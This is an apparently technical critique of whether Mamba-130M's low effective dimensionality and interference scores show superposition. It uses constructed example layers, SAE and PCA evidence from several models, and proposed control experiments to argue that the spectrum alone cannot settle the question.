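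### Checking 0.58 against 0.189

If 0.58 is the mean absolute cosine between feature directions, it is about twenty times the value for random directions in 768 dimensions, which is hard to describe as mild. If two features with value 1 each had a cosine of 0.58 with a third, absent feature, a tied readout would give the absent feature a value of 1.16.

This reading also conflicts with a participation ratio of 145. The mean of the squared cosines is at least the square of the mean absolute cosine, which is 0.58² = 0.336. For independent features with equal variance and directions of length 1, the relation between participation ratio and overlap then gives

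PR ≤ 1/0.336 ≈ 3

for any number of features. This is 0.4% of the hidden size instead of 18.9%. Conversely, a participation ratio of 145 limits the mean absolute cosine to √(1/145), or 0.083. The two scores therefore cannot describe the same set of features under these assumptions.

Correlated features, unequal variances or a different measure of effective dimensionality could remove the conflict. Suppose many feature directions share a common component that gives each pair a cosine of about 0.58, while their remaining parts spread evenly over 189 other dimensions. The participation ratio is then about 3, but the 90 percent count is 145.

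The conflict also disappears if 0.58 is a summed squared overlap, averaged over the features. For n independent features of equal variance, this average equals n/PR − 1, where PR is the participation ratio. With a participation ratio of 145 and 230 features, the number of entries in the paper's SAE, it is 0.58 or 0.59, depending on rounding. The match may be a coincidence, because trying several formulas makes it more likely that one will fit. If this reading is right, the scores describe fewer features than the layer has dimensions.

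The 0.58 may also come from comparing vectors with only positive entries, such as absolute activation values or SAE entries after a ReLU, rather than from overlap between feature directions. For unrelated vectors of this kind, the expected cosine is 0.5 if the entries are exponentially distributed and, as given earlier, 0.64 if they are half-normal, so 0.58 would be an ordinary value.

Uncentred activation vectors could also produce it. If the squared length of the average activation vector is 1.4 times the total variance around that average, the activation vectors of two random tokens have a cosine of about 0.58. After centring, the same activations could still have a participation ratio of 145.

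Researchers could separate these effects from relationships between the vectors by shuffling each coordinate's values among the vectors and recomputing the interference score. Shuffling preserves each coordinate's average and distribution of values but breaks the links between coordinates. If the score stayed near 0.58, the original score would not be evidence of overlapping features.

### The number of features the method could find

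Strong superposition in a layer of Mamba-130M would require more than 768 features. Mohan and colleagues extract features in two steps, neither of which allows that many. First, an SAE compresses the 768 activation values to 460 and then to 230, whereas an ordinary SAE expands them. Dictionary learning then describes the 230 values using 512 learned entries.

Mohan and colleagues chose this compression deliberately because they wanted a compact summary of the dominant variation in the activations. They describe their SAE as a low-rank projection rather than a large dictionary of monosemantic features. This is a reasonable choice for a paper about finding a few activations worth amplifying.

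The steering method uses a spike in SPD entropy to select a layer, then selects activations by their variance and by how much next-token accuracy changes when each one is set to zero. It does not use the three superposition scores, so problems with those scores do not count against the steering results.

However, the compression has disadvantages for detecting superposition. Rare features are the most likely to be in superposition, but they contribute little to the total variance, so a summary of the dominant variation is likely to lose them first.

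The second step can also create overlap that is not in the model. If 512 directions of length 1 share 230 dimensions, each direction's squared overlaps with the others must sum to at least 512/230 − 1, or about 1.2, on average. The researchers chose both numbers, so this minimum would apply even if Mamba stored every feature along its own perpendicular direction.

It is also unclear what direction an SAE feature would have in this design. The SAE has a two-layer encoder and a symmetric decoder, instead of the usual single decoder matrix with one column per feature. If the decoder also contains a ReLU, changing one of the 230 entries can shift the reconstruction in different directions depending on the other entries. An interference score for these features would need a rule for assigning each one a single direction.

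The results also do not show how well the method recovers the activations. Mohan and colleagues report reconstruction errors of 9,404.5 for the original Mamba and 238.2 for the steered version, but not the variance of the reconstructed values, which is needed to convert these errors to R² values.

The feature counts elsewhere in the paper are small. In the original model, 18.75% of the dictionary entries (96 of 512) count as active at a threshold of 0.1. A separate analysis of training finds 77 "emerging features" out of a possible 768, so that count could not exceed the number of dimensions either.

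The inference in the appendix may require only that the features outnumber the 145 or so effective dimensions, not all 768 dimensions. But 230 features could meet that condition without overlapping, because features with unequal variances could be perpendicular to one another and still have a participation ratio of 145.

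## Whether low effective dimensionality supports the superposition hypothesis

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan and colleagues argue from an effective dimensionality of 0.189 to superposition. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The layer's activations fill only r effective dimensions, where r is much smaller than the hidden size m.
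2. The layer represents more than r features.
3. Some features therefore share dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

Measuring the activations can show that their effective dimensionality, r, is low, but the conclusion that the layer uses superposition also depends on it representing more than r features. Mohan and colleagues assert that Mamba encodes "a larger number of features" in its limited dimensions, but they give no count in the passage. If the layer represents r features or fewer, each can have its own perpendicular direction, and the low effective dimensionality may only reflect how few features there are.

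### Five layers with known features

The table describes five constructed layers. Each has 768 dimensions, and the features are independent. In the first four, the features have equal variance and directions of length 1. In layers with more features than dimensions, only a handful of features are active at a time, so a suitable non-linear decoder can recover them.

| Layer | Features and directions | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Superposition |
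|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 7,680 distinct directions that cover all dimensions equally | 768 | 768 | Strong |
| Random | 7,680 random directions | 698 | 730 | Strong |
| Few | 154 perpendicular directions | 154 | 154 | None |
| Crowded | 3,840 random directions within 154 dimensions | 148 | 151 | Strong |
| Steep | 768 perpendicular directions, with variance 1/i² for feature i | 2.5 | 5.1 | None |

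The participation ratios of the even and random layers follow from the covariance matrix, which is v WWᵀ when the features are independent and each has variance v. In the even layer, WWᵀ equals n/m times the identity matrix, the condition Shi and colleagues give for the least total overlap. All m eigenvalues are then equal, so the participation ratio is m for any number of features.

For the random layer, the earlier relation between participation ratio and overlap applies. Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs has a squared overlap of 1/m on average, so

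PR ≈ n² / (n + n(n − 1)/m) = nm / (n + m − 1)

With n = 10m this is about 0.91m, or 698. The same formula applies to the crowded layer, with 154 in place of m. For the steep layer, the sum of 1/i² is close to π²/6 and the sum of 1/i⁴ is close to π⁴/90, which gives (π²/6)² / (π⁴/90) = 2.5.

The layer with few features and the crowded layer have nearly the same participation ratio, although the first has no superposition and the second has five features per dimension. If Mamba's 0.189 corresponds to a participation ratio of about 145, either kind of layer could produce it.

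The argument can fail even when both premises are true. In the steep layer, for example, the 768 features far outnumber the 2.5 effective dimensions, but the features are all perpendicular to each other.

The participation ratio does not measure whether features can be recovered either. Suppose the even layer's 7,680 features did not have distinct directions, and ten of them shared each of the 768 axes. The participation ratio would still be 768, but no decoder could separate the ten features on each axis.

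### Why the spectrum cannot settle the question

The problem extends beyond these examples, because a layer without superposition can have any covariance matrix. For a given matrix, one such layer has the principal components as its feature directions, and each direction carries one uncorrelated feature whose variance is the corresponding eigenvalue.

A layer *with* superposition can also have this covariance matrix. One can construct it from the even layer, where the variance is the same in every direction, by stretching or shrinking the space along each principal component until the variances match the eigenvalues. If no eigenvalue is zero, a decoder can undo this rescaling and recover the features as before, although in practice noise could hide features in the directions that shrank most. The layers with and without superposition differ in how activations combine on individual inputs,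 but no function of the spectrum, including the participation ratio, reflects that difference.

Correlated features are a further cause of low values. For n features of equal variance with perpendicular directions of length 1,

PR = n² / (n + Σ_{i≠j} r_ij²)

where r_ij is the correlation between the values of features i and j. This is the earlier relation between participation ratio and overlap, with correlations in place of overlaps. A correlation of 0.1 between two perpendicular features therefore has exactly the same effect as an overlap of 0.1 between two independent ones. If all pairs of 768 perpendicular features have a correlation of 0.1, the participation ratio falls from 768 to 89. A correlation of 0.075 is enough to lower it to about 145.

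If a layer with m dimensions represents at least m independent features with equal variance and random directions, its participation ratio is about m/2 or more. A value of 145 in 768 dimensions would therefore rule out this simple form of strong superposition. The superposition hypothesis would then need the further assumption that the features are correlated, differ in variance or are concentrated in part of the space.

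### The best case for the inference

Low effective dimensionality does imply superposition under three stricter conditions: the activations have no variance outside r directions, there are more than r features by a separate count, and no feature's value is a fixed weighted sum of the others' values. The last condition excludes cases such as two perpendicular features that always have equal values. When all three hold, the feature directions all lie in the same r dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular.

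Even this shows only that some features overlap, not that a decoder can recover them or that there are more than m of them.

Trained layers usually have some variance in every direction, so to apply to them, the argument has to hold when the activations lie mostly, but not entirely, in r dimensions. Suppose a separate count finds 600 independent features in a 768-dimensional layer, and 154 directions hold 99.9% of the variance. If the features have equal variance and directions of length 1, the squared lengths of their directions add up to 600, and only 0.1% of that total, or 0.6, lies outside the 154 directions. The features must then overlap heavily. Low effective dimensionality would be informative in this case, because the count alone would not imply any overlap: a 768-dimensional layer has room for 600 perpendicular features.

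If the features have unequal variances, the same measurements are compatible with no overlap. For example, 154 strong features could account for 99.9% of the variance and 446 weak ones for the remaining 0.1%, with all 600 in perpendicular directions. Each weak feature would then have about 1/2,900 of the variance of a strong one.

Differences in how often features are active could produce a gap of that size. A feature that equals 1 on half of all tokens and 0 otherwise has a variance of 0.25. If it equals 1 on only one token in 12,000, its variance is about 0.00008, or 1/3,000 as much. Superposition is most likely among rare features, which barely affect the participation ratio.

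Mohan and colleagues also report more direct evidence of sharing, but chance would produce most of it. For facts related to the capital of France, they list the coordinates involved in each fact and measure how much the lists overlap. In Mamba's first layer, pairs of facts from the same relation share an average of 744 coordinates. The reported overlap scores imply that each list contains about 756 of the 768 coordinates, and two random lists of that length would share about 744. Perpendicular directions can also use the same coordinates, so shared coordinates don't show that the facts' directions interfere.

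### Features in low-variance directions

Several experiments suggest that a layer's low-variance directions contain information the model needs, not just noise. The layer's effective dimensionality may therefore be a poor estimate of how many dimensions its features use.

In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) studied the residual stream of GPT-2. After block 3, two of the 768 principal components held 90% of the variance, so the participation ratio could not exceed 2.5. Salfati then kept only the strongest components in blocks 3 to 8 and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 47 corresponds to choosing among 47 equally likely tokens.

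| Components kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 | 100% | 47 |

Removing the weakest 512 components, which held about 0.1% of the variance, tripled the perplexity. The cut affected several blocks, so errors could accumulate from one block to the next, and the evaluation used only 16 text samples. The results still agree with Wang and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-8B needed 97% of the directions in its residual stream to preserve prediction quality.

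Salfati's explanation of the result is less convincing. He defines a direction's importance as its variance times the model's sensitivity to changes along it, and finds that sensitivity is about equal in all directions. He concludes that importance is spread broadly, but under his formula, equal sensitivity would make importance as concentrated as the variance.

Features found by SAEs also lie mostly outside the directions that determine the participation ratio. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The first principal component held 70 to 99.9% of the variance, so none of these layers could have a participation ratio above about 2. Delisle and Tan attribute this concentration to massive activations. Only about 1% of the live SAE entries were partly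 aligned with the first component, and nearly all the rest were close to perpendicular to it.

The usual reconstruction score can be high even when SAEs explain much less of the variance outside the first component. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. Delisle and Tan then removed the first component before training and added it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, this raised the share of the 50 most important entries that recurred in another training run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The entries that recur reliably therefore describe variation that barely affects the participation ratio.

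Experiments that Shi and colleagues review compare variance with behaviour more directly. In one, the direction with the most variance had no functional effect after the first token, although an SAE used 593 entries for it. In another, researchers split concept vectors into a component built from the model's output sensitivity and a remainder. The first component contained a median of 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it between two concepts put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. A larger effect was expected because the researchers chose the component for its expected effect on outputs, but the result shows that a component with little variance can strongly affect them. The models were proprietary, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication.

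*Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a language model on two datasets in succession and found that a linear probe could detect how recently the model had learned something. Activations for the two datasets overlapped completely when plotted along the first two principal components. The paper says this recency signal lies in low-variance directions, but the plot rules out only those two components, which together held less than 13% of the variance.

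*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives two reasons why PCA can miss features. First, much of the relevant information appears only in particular contexts, so it contributes little to the overall variance. Second, principal components must be perpendicular even when features overlap. In one benchmark, PCA did worse than most other methods, including SAEs, at detecting and steering concepts, although it outperformed SAEs in some tests of where a model stores information.

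### The argument from vocabulary size

Liu and colleagues argue for strong superposition by treating tokens as features and comparing a model's vocabulary size with its hidden size. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens but a hidden size of 768, so the tokens' output directions cannot all be perpendicular.

The argument shows that output directions overlap, but Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis does not measure intermediate layers. It also does not show that the final layer stores 50,257 independent values. The model's scores for the possible next tokens are linear functions of 768 numbers, so at most 768 of the scores can vary independently.

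The conclusion depends only on the vocabulary size and the hidden size, which the designers choose before training, so it holds whatever the spectrum. It would hold even if the final activations varied in only two dimensions. Each token could have an output direction at a different angle around a circle, and an activation along a token's direction would then give that token the highest score. Such a model would predict text badly, because tokens with neighbouring directions would always have similar scores, but its output directions would still overlap.

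Treating the tokens as the features in the second premise does not save the inference from low effective dimensionality to superposition. The 50,257 tokens outnumber the full 768 dimensions as well as the 145 effective ones, so the overlap would follow without measuring effective dimensionality.

### Opposite readings of effective rank

*Initial explorations*, an online tutorial, interprets effective rank in the opposite way from Mohan and colleagues, treating a higher effective rank of a layer's weights as a sign of more superposition. Its effective rank is roughly the number of singular directions needed to account for 99% of the variance.

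The tutorial finds an effective rank of 113 for the 128 neurons (88%) in the first layer of a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and calls this a high degree of superposition. For a layer of the image classifier ResNet-50, it finds 67 for 512 channels (13%) and calls this low. On that reading, Mamba's 0.189 would suggest little superposition. But the tutorial also says that a large gap between the number of neurons and the effective rank suggests a high degree of superposition, which contradicts its reading of ResNet-50.

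Either reading can be right if the appropriate quantity stays fixed. For independent features with equal variance, the participation ratio changes as follows in 768 dimensions:

| What changes | Arrangement | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features, with random directions | 100 features | 89 |
| | 768 features | 384 |
| | 7,680 features | 698 |
| Overlap, with 768 features | Perpendicular directions | 768 |
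| | Random directions | 384 |
| | Random directions within 154 dimensions | 128 |

Adding features raises the participation ratio, while increasing the overlap of a fixed number of features lowers it. Researchers studying a trained model know neither the number of features nor their overlap, so they cannot tell whether a low ratio reflects few features or high overlap.

### How likely a low value is either way

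A measurement supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In terms of odds,

odds after = odds before × P(low value | superposition) / P(low value | no superposition)

Suppose someone thinks superposition is 80% likely, and that low effective dimensionality has a 95% chance of occurring with superposition and a 90% chance without it. Observing low effective dimensionality raises their estimate only to about 81%. If the two chances were equal, the estimate would not change.

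These probabilities are illustrative, but there are reasons to think the real ones are similar to each other. The middle layers of all ten models in Delisle and Tan's study must have participation ratios of about 2 or less, and massive activations would produce such values whether or not other features overlap. Correlated features and unequal variances also lower the participation ratio with or without superposition.

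In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, a given effective dimensionality can be equally likely with or without superposition. The participation ratio is 2 both for two dense features with perpendicular directions and for five sparse features arranged in a pentagon, although only the five sparse features are in superposition.

Nobody can directly measure how likely a low participation ratio would be in a language model without superposition, because no trained model is known to be free of it. Researchers could instead train small networks on artificial data with realistic frequencies and correlations, vary whether the features need to share dimensions, and compare the participation ratios. Mamba would need its own comparison, since most existing measurements come from transformers. If Mamba's value does correspond to 145 dimensions, it is higher than the participation ratios of many transformers,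 so it may not count as low.

### Controls that would make the measurement informative

Measuring an untrained copy of the model would show how much of a low effective dimensionality comes from the architecture and the text. If the copy had a similar value, the low value would not be evidence about anything the model learned. A difference would show that training changed the spectrum, but training could have done this by creating massive activations.

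Comparing a trained model with an untrained copy can also help show whether recovered features reflect learning. Shi and colleagues describe such a test on a transformer trained to predict chess moves. SAEs scored up to 0.48 on the trained model and 0.11 on a copy with random weights, on a measure of how well individual SAE entries detect properties of the board. But probes on a random model scored 0.89 for castling rights, which are partly predictable from the move number, so a good score on a single property may reflect the text alone.

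Researchers could separate the effects of variance from those of sparse features by comparing real activations with shuffled data that has the same spectrum. They could express each activation vector in terms of the principal components, shuffle each component's values independently across tokens, and convert the result back. This keeps the variance of each component and leaves the components nearly uncorrelated, so the participation ratio hardly changes, but it breaks up the combinations of component values that individual features produce. If an SAE found just as many apparent features in the shuffled data as in the real data, that count would not be evidence of superposition.

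In a related experiment reviewed by Shi and colleagues, Gao and colleagues fitted SAEs to random Gaussian data with the same number of dimensions as GPT-2 Small's activations. As dictionary size increased, reconstruction error fell much faster for the real activations (fitted exponent −0.26) than for the random data (−0.04). This suggests that the activations have structure that the random data lack. However, the random data did not match the activations' spectrum, so uneven variance in the activations may explain part of the difference.

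Removing outliers would show whether the low value describes ordinary tokens. When Delisle and Tan excluded the first position in Llama-3.1-8B, the share of variance in the first principal component fell from 97% to 3%, so the participation ratio must have risen from about 1 to at least 33. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7% after the same exclusion, so researchers should also look for outliers at other positions.

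The second premise requires a count of recoverable features. One could start by counting the SAE entries that recur across training runs. In the five models where the first component caused the most trouble, 47 to 63% of Delisle and Tan's live entries matched an entry in another run with a cosine of at least 0.7. The SAEs had four entries per dimension, so if nearly all were live, about 1.9 to 2.5 entries per dimension recurred. Random directions would almost never match so closely. But feature splitting can inflate this count, and matching directions do not show that the SAE recovers the features' values.

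Even if the values could be recovered accurately, that would not show that the model uses them. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that every pairwise combination of input features, such as "this text is French and mentions a dog", can be read from a suitable random one-layer network. A decoder can therefore read out features that the network was never trained to compute.

Testing whether a model uses a feature requires an intervention experiment. In one such experiment, GPT-2 Small had to complete a sentence with the correct name. SAEs with frozen random directions gave much poorer control over the answer than trained SAEs did.

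Removing one neuron that detects French text raised the loss by 8% in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Other neurons in the larger model may carry most of the same information, so testing single neurons could underestimate how much the model uses the French feature.
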